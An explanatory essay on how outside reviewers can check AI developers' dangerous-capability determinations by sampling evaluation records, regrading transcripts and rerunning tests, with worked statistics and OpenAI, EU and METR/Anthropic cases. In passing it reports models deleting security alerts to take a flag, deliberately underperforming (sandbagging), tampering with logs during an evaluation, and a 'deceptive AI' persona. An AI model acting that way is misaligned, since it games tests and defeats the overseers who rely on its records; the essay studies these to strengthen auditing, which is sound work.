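# Testing AI developers' risk determinations by sampling records and re-running assessments

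## How a developer gets from test records to a risk determination

A risk determination is an AI developer's formal decision about how dangerous one of its own models could be. Usually the developer decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. Sometimes it instead places a risk at a given level, such as "low". Both kinds of decision rest partly on judgement. An external reviewer (a person or body outside the developer, with or without access to its private evidence) can test the decision by sampling the records of the developer's evaluations, rescoring them, and running the evaluations again on the model. How much the reviewer can learn depends on what the developer recorded.

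Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. These low scores suggest that outsiders have little to check a decision against. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached, and most companies reserve discretion over big steps such as pausing development. The scorers read documents and did not observe practice, so a low score doesn't show that a company decides badly.

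OpenAI's determinations are good examples because the company has published a fair amount about how it reached them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the obstacles that now keep attackers from working at scale. It might do so by carrying out whole attacks on its own against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws.

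On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has enough detail to trace the decision through seven steps:

1. choosing the tasks;
2. eliciting the model's best performance on them;
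3. grading the attempts;
4. combining the grades into scores;
5. setting a cut-off for each score;
6. deciding whether the results meet the wording of the threshold;
7. weighing all the evidence into a decision.

OpenAI doesn't divide its process this way itself, and in practice the steps overlap.

### Choosing the tasks and getting the model to try

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden. It then tested discovery with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. It tested end-to-end attacks with its own Cyber Range, a set of 15 scenarios in an emulated network, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set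 of real vulnerabilities in web applications.

Developers normally write down which tasks an evaluation includes, and sometimes also which ones they left out. OpenAI disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because it had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own systems. The model scored 90% on those 34. Its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77%, if it had failed the six missing challenges, to about 92%, if it had solved them all. A reviewer could eliminate that wide range by running the six.

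It is less clear whether these were the right tasks. OpenAI doesn't name the incidents from which it derived the skills. An in-house expert sorted the capture-the-flag challenges by difficulty, and the company reported only the hardest group. Using web-application bugs to measure an attacker's consistency also needs some justification. OpenAI's own specialists consider these bugs relatively straightforward, and the company concedes that they matter less in real operations than flaws in operating systems. A reviewer could read every record of these tests and still not learn of a dangerous skill that none of the tasks covered.

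Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. Much of that effort goes into the harness, which is the software, tools and prompts through which the model works on a task. OpenAI commits to testing with the highest settings, the best scaffolding available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it still treats any single result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of the model. Developers routinely record settings and prompts. They also have to judge when to stop trying for a better result, and often the only trace of that decision is the absence of further attempts.

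Results from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, suggest how much the harness could matter. OpenAI reports that the model succeeded on 86% of Irregular's network-attack challenges using OpenAI's Codex software. GPT-5.2-thinking, an older model with a much weaker Cyber Range record, succeeded on 100% using Irregular's own harness. The older model may have been better at these challenges, but it seems at least as likely that the harness accounts for some of the difference. Nobody can compare the two figures properly until someone runs both models the same way. Budgets matter too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tens of hours of work, so a test with a much smaller budget may well underestimate what the model can do.

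Sometimes a product changes during a test. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was evaluating ChatGPT agent, a web-browsing assistant that OpenAI released in July 2025. Partway through, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after one round of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds. On two of the group's tests, it then scored lower than o3, an earlier model. OpenAI recorded this in the agent's system card. Without that note, anyone who looked only at the scores would have attributed them to the model's limits rather than to the change in the product.

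### Grading the attempts and combining the grades

Each attempt at a task produces a transcript, the full log of what the model did. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each transcript. The transcripts, prompts, scores, settings and notes make up the evaluation record.

Grading a capture-the-flag test takes more than checking whether the model retrieved the flag, because the model may have reached it in a way nobody intended. GPT-5.3-Codex did this twice on the Cyber Range. In EDR Evasion, a scenario about working without setting off security alarms, the model set them off, found a key in a stray log, used it to delete the alerts, and then took the flag. In HTTPS Oracle, it read a password out of logging traffic instead of breaking the faulty encryption. OpenAI closed both holes, after which the model solved HTTPS Oracle properly and failed EDR Evasion. The published score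 is therefore 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), whereas counting captured flags would have given 13 (87%). OpenAI's staff found the unintended solutions by reading the transcripts, which is a strong argument for grading the transcripts again. It is less clear whether they were right to take away the EDR Evasion pass, since a real intruder would also delete the alerts.

OpenAI's Cyber Range results contain a smaller inconsistency. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token, but its table lists that pass under GPT-5.2-Codex, and the totals add up only if the table is right. OpenAI had also fixed an unintended weakness in Leaked Token that was discovered around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, so the model may have passed by exploiting it. The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't depend on any of this. Readers can find the inconsistency from the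 public page alone, but they would need the transcripts to check whether the pass came through the weakness.

Free-text answers leave the grader more discretion. OpenAI used an older model, o1-preview, to grade ChatGPT agent's answers to long-form biology questions. It checked the grader's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the marking rubric in response. Scores can also change after publication. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on a test of laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. In the ChatGPT agent system card, it replaced that figure with one below the expert median, after further work to remove answers that a browsing model could look up.

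Developers also need a rule for scoring refusals. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 30% of the questions, which lowered its published score. When deciding about thresholds, OpenAI counts these responses as successes. This is a sensible, cautious choice, but it means the published score and the score used for the decision can differ by as much as 30 points. A reviewer who regrades the transcripts therefore needs to know which rule the developer used.

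The formulas for combining grades are always written down somewhere, because a computer has to run them, and the choice of formula can change the score a lot. One common score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and reported pass@12. If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, a random 12 of them will include it with probability 12/16, so the challenge scores 0.75. Under pass@1 it would score 1/16, or about 0.06. (OpenAI adds that it used "the best set of rollouts", and it isn't clear how that affects the score.) On the Cyber Range, a scenario counts as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is already 56% when p is 0.05. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI used pass@1, averaged over three attempts. Counting the best of 16 attempts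 suits an attacker who can retry freely, while pass@1 is more relevant to one who has to stay hidden.

A score also depends on how the developer treats missing results. GPT-5.2-thinking's 47% on the Cyber Range is 7 passes out of 15 scenarios, but OpenAI's table has no result for that model on four of them. It passed 64% of the other 11. Counting the missing four as failures is reasonable because the related model GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, but it is still an assumption. Confidence intervals can also leave out some of the uncertainty. OpenAI computed them for ChatGPT agent by resampling the attempts at each problem, and it warns that they reflect variation between attempts but miss much of the variation that comes from which problems are in the test.

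### From a score to the words of the threshold

A developer needs a cut-off to turn a test score into a risk determination. OpenAI calls its cut-offs "indicative thresholds" and commits to setting them in advance. The number and its date are easy to record, but the justification for the number can be weak. On one biology test, OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, which is roughly the third-best score. The comparison group can also change. For what appears to be the same set of 350 virology questions, OpenAI cited an average human score of 40% in the ChatGPT agent card and a median expert score of 22.1% in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Every model it tested beat both scores, so the change didn't affect the result, but it might have with a weaker model.

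The text of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives no numerical cut-offs for the three cyber tests. OpenAI had stated in the preceding model's system card that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", and later explained that the model lacked the necessary operational consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI ties to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. The two models scored the same on capture-the-flag, but on the Cyber Range the older model scored 53% and the newer one 80%. GPT-5.2-Codex may have fallen short on the Cyber Range, but a reader can't tell without the cut-offs.

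Some developers deliberately set a cut-off below the capability level they are concerned about, as an early warning. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks but did not reach the capability level itself. Google responded by speeding up its work on mitigations, and wrote that later revisions might reach that level.

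Next the developer has to relate the scores to the threshold's wording, which takes more than the test records. The High threshold refers to operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI points out that the Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an intrusion and respond, and has less clutter than a real network. For that reason it calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, but it doesn't specify what would be sufficient.

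OpenAI's description of the High threshold also varies between documents. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits (which use flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The same results could meet one version of the threshold but not the other, because assisting is a much lower bar than automating a whole operation, while a remote zero-day against a well-defended system is a higher bar than an "operationally relevant" vulnerability. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous about internal use and said it had meant to require certain safeguards only where High cyber capability was combined with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. By August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to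 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework. A reviewer therefore has to establish which text the developer was applying when it made its determination, and how it interpreted that text.

The last step is to weigh the evidence. OpenAI compiles the test results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. OpenAI says the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and promises to document the panel's decision and reasoning. A written record should therefore exist, but it may not show how much each piece of evidence counted.

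GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's three tests but solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. On its face, that test is closer to the wording of the High threshold than a set of web-application bugs is. OpenAI reports the result but doesn't explain how it affected the decision. Some of the evidence at this stage also comes from surveys. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent and filled in a survey for OpenAI, and Anthropic has drawn on a survey of its own staff.

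### Four kinds of determination

The evidence needed to prove a developer wrong depends on what the developer claimed. The simplest claim is a rule-out, a determination that the model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI made one for GPT-5.3-Codex alongside the cyber decision, ruling out High in AI self-improvement based on two tests, one of which consists of just 20 problems that had delayed its own researchers. A rule-out can be wrong because the testers elicited too little of the model's ability, chose tasks that missed the skill, or set the cut-off too high. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, as Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes does on biology and chemistry questions. A few sound transcripts of the model doing what the developer said it couldn't do may be enough to disprove a rule-out, whereas thousands of failures only make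 it more plausible.

A precautionary classification treats a model as over a threshold without finding that it is. OpenAI did this in biology for ChatGPT agent, where High means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so. It argued that several improvements, each minor in isolation, could together put a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who could not "say for sure" that the agent could enable a novice but believed that a release without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI repeated the classification for GPT-5 in almost the same words. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside reading of the agent's results, found them similar to those of older models such as o3. If that is right, the scores did not require the new classification,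 which depended mostly on how OpenAI weighed the evidence.

Proving that a model falls short of the threshold isn't enough to refute a precautionary classification, because the developer claimed only that it couldn't rule out that the model reached it. The classification is wrong if the developer's evidence at the time did rule that out or, more seriously, if the evidence already established the capability, in which case "precaution" understated it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence, but Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that this was "our first model that hits 'high'". A social media post isn't a determination, but a reviewer might reasonably ask which statement better matched the internal report.

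OpenAI's risk determination for GPT-6 Astra changed from precautionary to positive in under four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that threshold, the first model to do so. A positive finding can be wrong because the model saw the answers in training, the test had a loophole, a person did part of the work, or the finding claims more than the evidence supports.

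Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had yet reported. In expert-led assessments, it also took over a machine through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is strong evidence, but the framework's first route to Critical requires working zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention, and the published examples concern a browser and an operating system. The other route requires novel attack strategies, carried out end to end from a high-level goal. OpenAI may well have more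 evidence than it published. A reviewer would want to know how many systems counted as "many" and what the experts did in the expert-led assessments.

The remaining kind is a graded level, where a developer places a risk on a scale, such as "low". OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work. Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models this way, and has changed the rating. A graded level is wrong if the true risk lies outside the range the word stands for, but the word may not stand for a defined range. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If nobody has said how likely or how severe a "low" risk may be, evidence can cast doubt on the rating but can hardly refute it.

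### Testing a decision that asserts no finding

A reviewer can test a good deal even when a classification is precautionary. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had met each of the company's "canary thresholds", the cut-offs on the three cyber tests. A reviewer who has the cut-offs can check this by regrading the transcripts and rerunning the tests. The reviewer can also check whether OpenAI applied the same cut-offs to GPT-5.2-Codex, which matters because the company added scenarios to the Cyber Range between the two decisions.

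A reviewer can also examine the doubt itself, because "cannot rule out" reflects how much testing the developer has done so far as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's doubt about Astra lasted 25 days and ended when the company ran more evaluations. For ChatGPT agent, the obvious further test would have been a laboratory study with novices, and OpenAI lists wet-lab studies among the deeper research that its advisory panel can request. A reviewer could ask whether the panel requested one and, if not, why. A developer that stays in doubt for model after model and never runs an available test is choosing to remain in doubt.

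A developer that rates a model High as a precaution has also ruled out Critical. That second decision has larger consequences, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did offer some evidence against Critical. Outside experts probed whether the model could help to design new biological threats, and rated none of the sessions Critical. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI argues at length that it can't rule out High in cybersecurity but gives no separate argument against Critical. It could probably have made one, since the model failed the hardest defence-evasion scenarios. Still, wrongly ruling out Critical would be the most serious error, and a reviewer can test that decision like any other rule-out, by trying harder to make the model succeed.

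Most of these checks need more than a system card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They argue that reviewers need secure access to private records. If a reviewer had every transcript, settings file and memo to the advisory panel, which of the seven steps could they check, and which would still depend on a judgement whose reasons nobody had written down?

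## What a sample of evaluation records can show

A developer makes only a few risk determinations a year, too few for a reviewer to sample. But each one is based on hundreds or thousands of transcripts, scores and tasks, which a reviewer can sample. Sampling is most useful for checking grades, because each grade is a small decision that someone else can repeat. It can also reveal faulty tasks, but it can't make up for missing tasks or weak elicitation, which make the score too low even when every grade is right.

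### Choosing what to draw

The reviewer first chooses a sampling unit, the kind of item to draw and check. The transcript is the natural unit for finding misgraded attempts, while the task is the natural unit for finding faulty tasks. A broken task spoils every attempt at it, so 16 transcripts from one broken task would all show the same fault.

The unit also has to suit how the developer combines its grades, because a low error rate per transcript can produce a high one per scenario. On OpenAI's Cyber Range, one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario. If 5% of the attempts marked as fails were really passes, scattered at random, a scenario with 16 recorded fails would more likely than not deserve a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, or 48 transcripts at 16 attempts each, so one reviewer could read them all instead of sampling.

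Next the reviewer needs a sampling frame, the complete list of records from which to draw. In a simple random sample, every record on the list has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the reviewer splits the list into groups, draws at random within each group, and weights each group's result by its size. It makes sense to group passes and fails separately, because errors in them have opposite effects. Wrong fails understate the model's ability and can undermine a finding that it has not crossed a risk threshold, while wrong passes overstate its ability and can undermine a finding that it has. In a targeted sample, the reviewer picks records for a reason, such as an attempt that nearly succeeded or a transcript that stops oddly early. Targeting is often the quickest way to find an error, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors there are.

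If the developer selects the records, the reviewer has to trust the developer that the selection was random. A careful reviewer would therefore make the selection, after first asking the developer for a numbered list of all the records and a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file). Only then would the reviewer generate random numbers and ask for the matching records.

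### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose that a fraction p of the records on the list have the wrong grade, and the reviewer draws n of them at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who finds no errors wants to know how large p could be before such a clean result became implausible. The usual convention treats anything with less than a 5% chance as implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

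p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean sample of that size would turn up less than once in 20 draws. (That is a statement about how often the method misleads. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular developer's error rate is below the limit.)

If every record in a random sample is clean, the sample must include at least 59 records to put the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty records below 5%, and at least 299 to put it below 1%. Five clean records put the limit at about 45%. For samples of more than about 30, dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same limit.

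The length of the list hardly matters unless the sample covers a good part of it, in which case the reviewer can claim a slightly lower maximum error rate. If 59 records from a list of 320 are clean, the reviewer can say with the same confidence that at most 14 of the 320 (4.4%) are wrong.

The formula assumes that the reviewer drew each record separately. Picking ten tasks and reading six attempts at each is often more convenient, but those 60 transcripts provide less information than 60 separate draws if a grader who misjudges one attempt at a task tends to misjudge the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per task and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same task are correlated, from 0 to 1. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 transcripts are equivalent to about 17 separate draws, and the limit from a clean sample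 rises from about 5% to about 16%.

### The EU's five random samples

The EU already asks some AI developers for random samples from their model evaluations. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these companies. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include "at least five random sample of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". The wording is ungrammatical, but it most naturally means five records per evaluation, such as five transcripts.

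If the AI Office regraded five transcripts and agreed with every grade, the error rate for that evaluation could still be as high as 45%. Five records are better at exposing common faults. If a fault affects a fraction p of the records, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. That chance is 97% if the harness breaks in half of all attempts, 41% if it breaks in a tenth, and 23% if it breaks in a twentieth. The Code's stated purpose is only "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results, and five transcripts may well be enough to show a reader what a test involved.

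Pooling the samples tightens the limit only on the average error rate. If a company reported twelve evaluations and all 60 sampled records were clean, the limit on the average error rate across those evaluations would be 4.9%, but the limit for any single evaluation would still be 45%. A determination often depends on one or two evaluations, and those could be the badly graded ones.

The more useful provision lets the AI Office later ask for "a sufficiently large number" of random samples. The Code doesn't define "sufficiently large", but by the formula above it would be 59 records if the Office can tolerate a 5% error rate, and 299 if it can tolerate only 1%.

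The signatory supplies the samples, and Measure 7.3 gives the Office no way to check that they are random. The measure covers inputs, outputs and a description of how the company scored the evaluation, but it doesn't expressly require the grade that each sampled record received. Without those grades, the Office could grade the records itself but couldn't count how often it disagreed with the company. The Code also requires companies to keep certain documentation for at least ten years after release, including a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, but it doesn't mention transcripts. A company could arguably follow that wording and still have nothing to send if the Office asked for a larger sample.

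### When the sample contains errors

An invented example shows what a reviewer can do when the sample isn't clean. Suppose that a developer runs 500 attempts at a set of tasks, grades 180 of them as passes (36%), and rules out a dangerous capability because the score is below its cut-off of 50%. A reviewer draws 60 of the 320 fails at random, grades them again, and concludes that 9 were really passes. (Graders can disagree for good reasons, so assume that a second expert has confirmed all nine.)

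Nine out of 60 is 15%. At that rate, 48 of the 320 fails are wrong, so the best estimate of the true number of passes is 180 + 48 = 228, or 45.6%. The developer understated the score by nearly ten points, but the corrected score is still below the cut-off.

The score could still be over the cut-off, though. It reaches 50% at 250 passes, which would take 70 wrong fails, or 21.9% of the 320. Extending the earlier calculation, the reviewer finds that at an error rate of 24.7%, a sample of 60 would contain nine or fewer errors only 5% of the time. That rate would mean about 79 wrong fails, 259 passes, and a score of 51.8%. Because the reviewer has checked nearly a fifth of the fails, a more exact calculation lowers the limit to 76 wrong fails and a score of 51.2%. Both scores are above 50%, so although the best estimate supports the developer's rule-out, the sample is too small to settle it.

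Grading more records could settle the question. If the reviewer had regraded 120 fails and found 18 errors, the same proportion as before, the upper limit would have been a score of about 49% and the rule-out would have stood. But the reviewer should fix the sample size before starting, because someone who keeps adding records until the limit drops below 50% will wrongly confirm a rule-out more than 5% of the time. Regrading all 320 fails would remove the sampling error. At 15 minutes each, that would take 80 hours, which seems little work for such an important decision, though transcripts of day-long tasks would take far longer to read.

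The example also treats all 180 passes as correct, which is cautious when the reviewer is testing a rule-out but biases the estimate upwards. If 10% of the passes in a sample were found to be wrong, the estimate would fall by 18, to 210 out of 500 (42%).

The same nine errors would also give a different estimate if the reviewer had drawn the 60 fails another way. Suppose 80 of the 320 fails were near misses and the other 240 failed early. The reviewer draws 30 from each group and finds 8 errors among the near misses and 1 among the early failures. The projected number of wrong fails is now 80 × 8/30 + 240 × 1/30, or about 29 instead of 48, and the estimated score is 42% instead of 45.6%. A reader told only that a reviewer "checked 60 fails and found 9 errors" couldn't tell which estimate applies.

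These limits all concern the grading of one fixed set of 500 attempts. If the developer ran the model on another 500, chance could move the score by about four points either way, even if the grading were perfect and the attempts were independent.

### How much error a determination can tolerate

The 15% error rate mattered because the score was fairly close to the cut-off. The tolerable error rate is the share of fails that would have to be wrong for the corrected score to reach the cut-off. For a score s and a cut-off c, it is (c − s)/(1 − s). The table gives this rate for four possible scores on 500 attempts, with a cut-off of 50%. The last column gives the smallest random sample of fails that, if it contained no wrong fails, would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate below the tolerable rate.

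| Developer's score | Recorded fails | Wrong fails needed to reach 50% | Tolerable error rate | Clean records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 200 | 44.4% | 6 |
| 36% | 320 | 70 | 21.9% | 13 |
| 45% | 275 | 25 | 9.1% | 32 |
| 48% | 260 | 10 | 3.8% | 77 |

A reviewer can therefore confirm a very low score with a handful of records. Confirming a score just under the cut-off takes many more, and is possible only if the reviewer disagrees with few of them. With a 50% cut-off, the five records that the EU Code requires would be enough to confirm only a score below about 9%, even if the reviewer found no errors in them.

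The calculation depends on knowing the cut-off. A reviewer who had the transcripts of OpenAI's cyber tests without the unpublished cut-offs could estimate how many grades were wrong, but couldn't tell whether the errors were enough to change the result.

### Why a targeted sample can't be projected

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 coding problems drawn from real open-source software. A model writes a fix for each problem, which must pass automated tests. AI developers widely used the benchmark to measure progress in coding until an audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious faults in it.

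OpenAI audited 138 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct fixes. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

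The 59% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. A test that rejects correct fixes is one reason a model keeps failing a problem, so flaws were likely to be common in this group. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, or about 16%, even if the other 362 are perfect. The audit's figures set no useful upper limit, because the total would be 89% if all 362 were flawed too.

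A small random sample would have narrowed that range a great deal. If the engineers had also reviewed 59 of the other 362 problems, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong, the upper limit for that group would have been about 18 flawed problems. The total would then have been between 82 and about 100, or 16% to 20% of the benchmark. Reviewers can use both methods, with a targeted sample to find as many faults as possible and a random one to put an upper limit on how many they might have missed.

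At least 16% of the 500 problems were flawed, even though all of them had passed a 2024 screening in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. The flattening of scores may therefore have reflected the limits of the test rather than a halt in models' improvement.

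The benchmark also had a fault that pushed scores up. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. Regrading wouldn't catch this, because the remembered fixes pass the tests.

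### Records missing from the list

All of these calculations cover only the records on the list, so they can't account for any that are missing. Runs may be missing because they crashed, because somebody considered them invalid, or because the results were unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the list is complete.

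Missing records can easily change a result. Suppose the developer in the invented example had planned 540 attempts, but the list contains only 500. In the worst case, all 40 missing attempts were passes, and the estimate would rise from 228 out of 500 to 268 out of 540, or 49.6%, which is almost at the cut-off before allowing for sampling error. Most missing runs probably have ordinary explanations, but the reviewer needs either those explanations or the 40 transcripts.

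The simplest test of completeness is to count the transcripts. There should be as many as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts at each, which for the Cyber Range is 15 scenarios times 16 attempts, or 240. A shorter list would mean that some transcripts are missing. A longer one would mean that OpenAI ran some attempts more than once, and the reviewer would want to know how it chose between them. OpenAI's reference to a "best" set of capture-the-flag attempts suggests that there were other sets.

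A stronger test starts from a source that the evaluation team doesn't control. Every run uses computing power, so it should leave traces in the job scheduler or the usage accounts. The reviewer draws runs at random from that source and looks for each one on the list. If all 59 runs in a sample are there, the same formula as before gives a share of missing runs below 5%. If only 45 out of 50 are there, the list is probably about 90% complete, and the reviewer can ask about the other five. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the private information that auditors should be able to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that auditors also obtain the raw logs of adversarial testing, including the attempted attacks and the model's responses.

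Discarded checkpoints are harder to detect. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, and developers often test several before release. A list might contain every run on the final version and none on an earlier one that behaved worse. The reviewer can ask for a register of all checkpoints and the tests run on each. Outside testers may also have their own records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, whose report examined whether its models might sabotage people's work, gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots, and received evidence about it. The reviewer can also compare the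 fingerprints of the tested and released versions, a check that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* also recommends.

A listed record can still be false. Cryptographic signatures help by showing that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but they don't show that the file was accurate to begin with or that no other files existed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the integrity of records and their completeness as separate conditions, and warns that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside the agent's own log. The model under test may also interfere with the records. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Reviewers should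 therefore prefer logs that the model could not edit.

How much a gap matters depends on the claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, describes an automated scan that Anthropic ran on the model's training environments to find ones that rewarded seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. If the claim were about the proportion of environments that rewarded seeking power, leaving out 4% could shift that figure by at most four percentage points. But if the worry is a small number of very bad environments, all of them could be in the missing 4%. Anthropic had people do a basic check that the unscanned environments looked no more worrying than the rest, and METR reported that this substantially reduced its uncertainty. A basic check seems proportionate, though checking a random sample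 of the unscanned environments and stating its size would have let readers judge for themselves.

### The sample data that METR received

For its October 2025 review, METR obtained several kinds of private evidence from Anthropic, including "unredacted sample data from alignment assessments" that Anthropic had carried out for the Claude 4 system card. These assessments look for signs that a model has harmful aims or deceives its users. METR doesn't state how many records it received, who chose them, or how, and it doesn't estimate an error rate from them.

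Without that information, nobody can calculate a limit on the error rate. If Anthropic picked the records to illustrate its methods, they may have helped METR understand the assessments, but they can't show how often the assessments went wrong. METR could have calculated a first limit on grading errors by choosing 59 transcripts at random from a numbered list of all of them.

The most important correction that METR describes came from asking Anthropic questions. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts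 of its report. A sample of evaluation transcripts would probably have missed this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records for the model.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Even if METR had picked that person at random, the 95% confidence upper limit on the share of employees whose accounts would be substantially inconsistent with the answers would be 95%.

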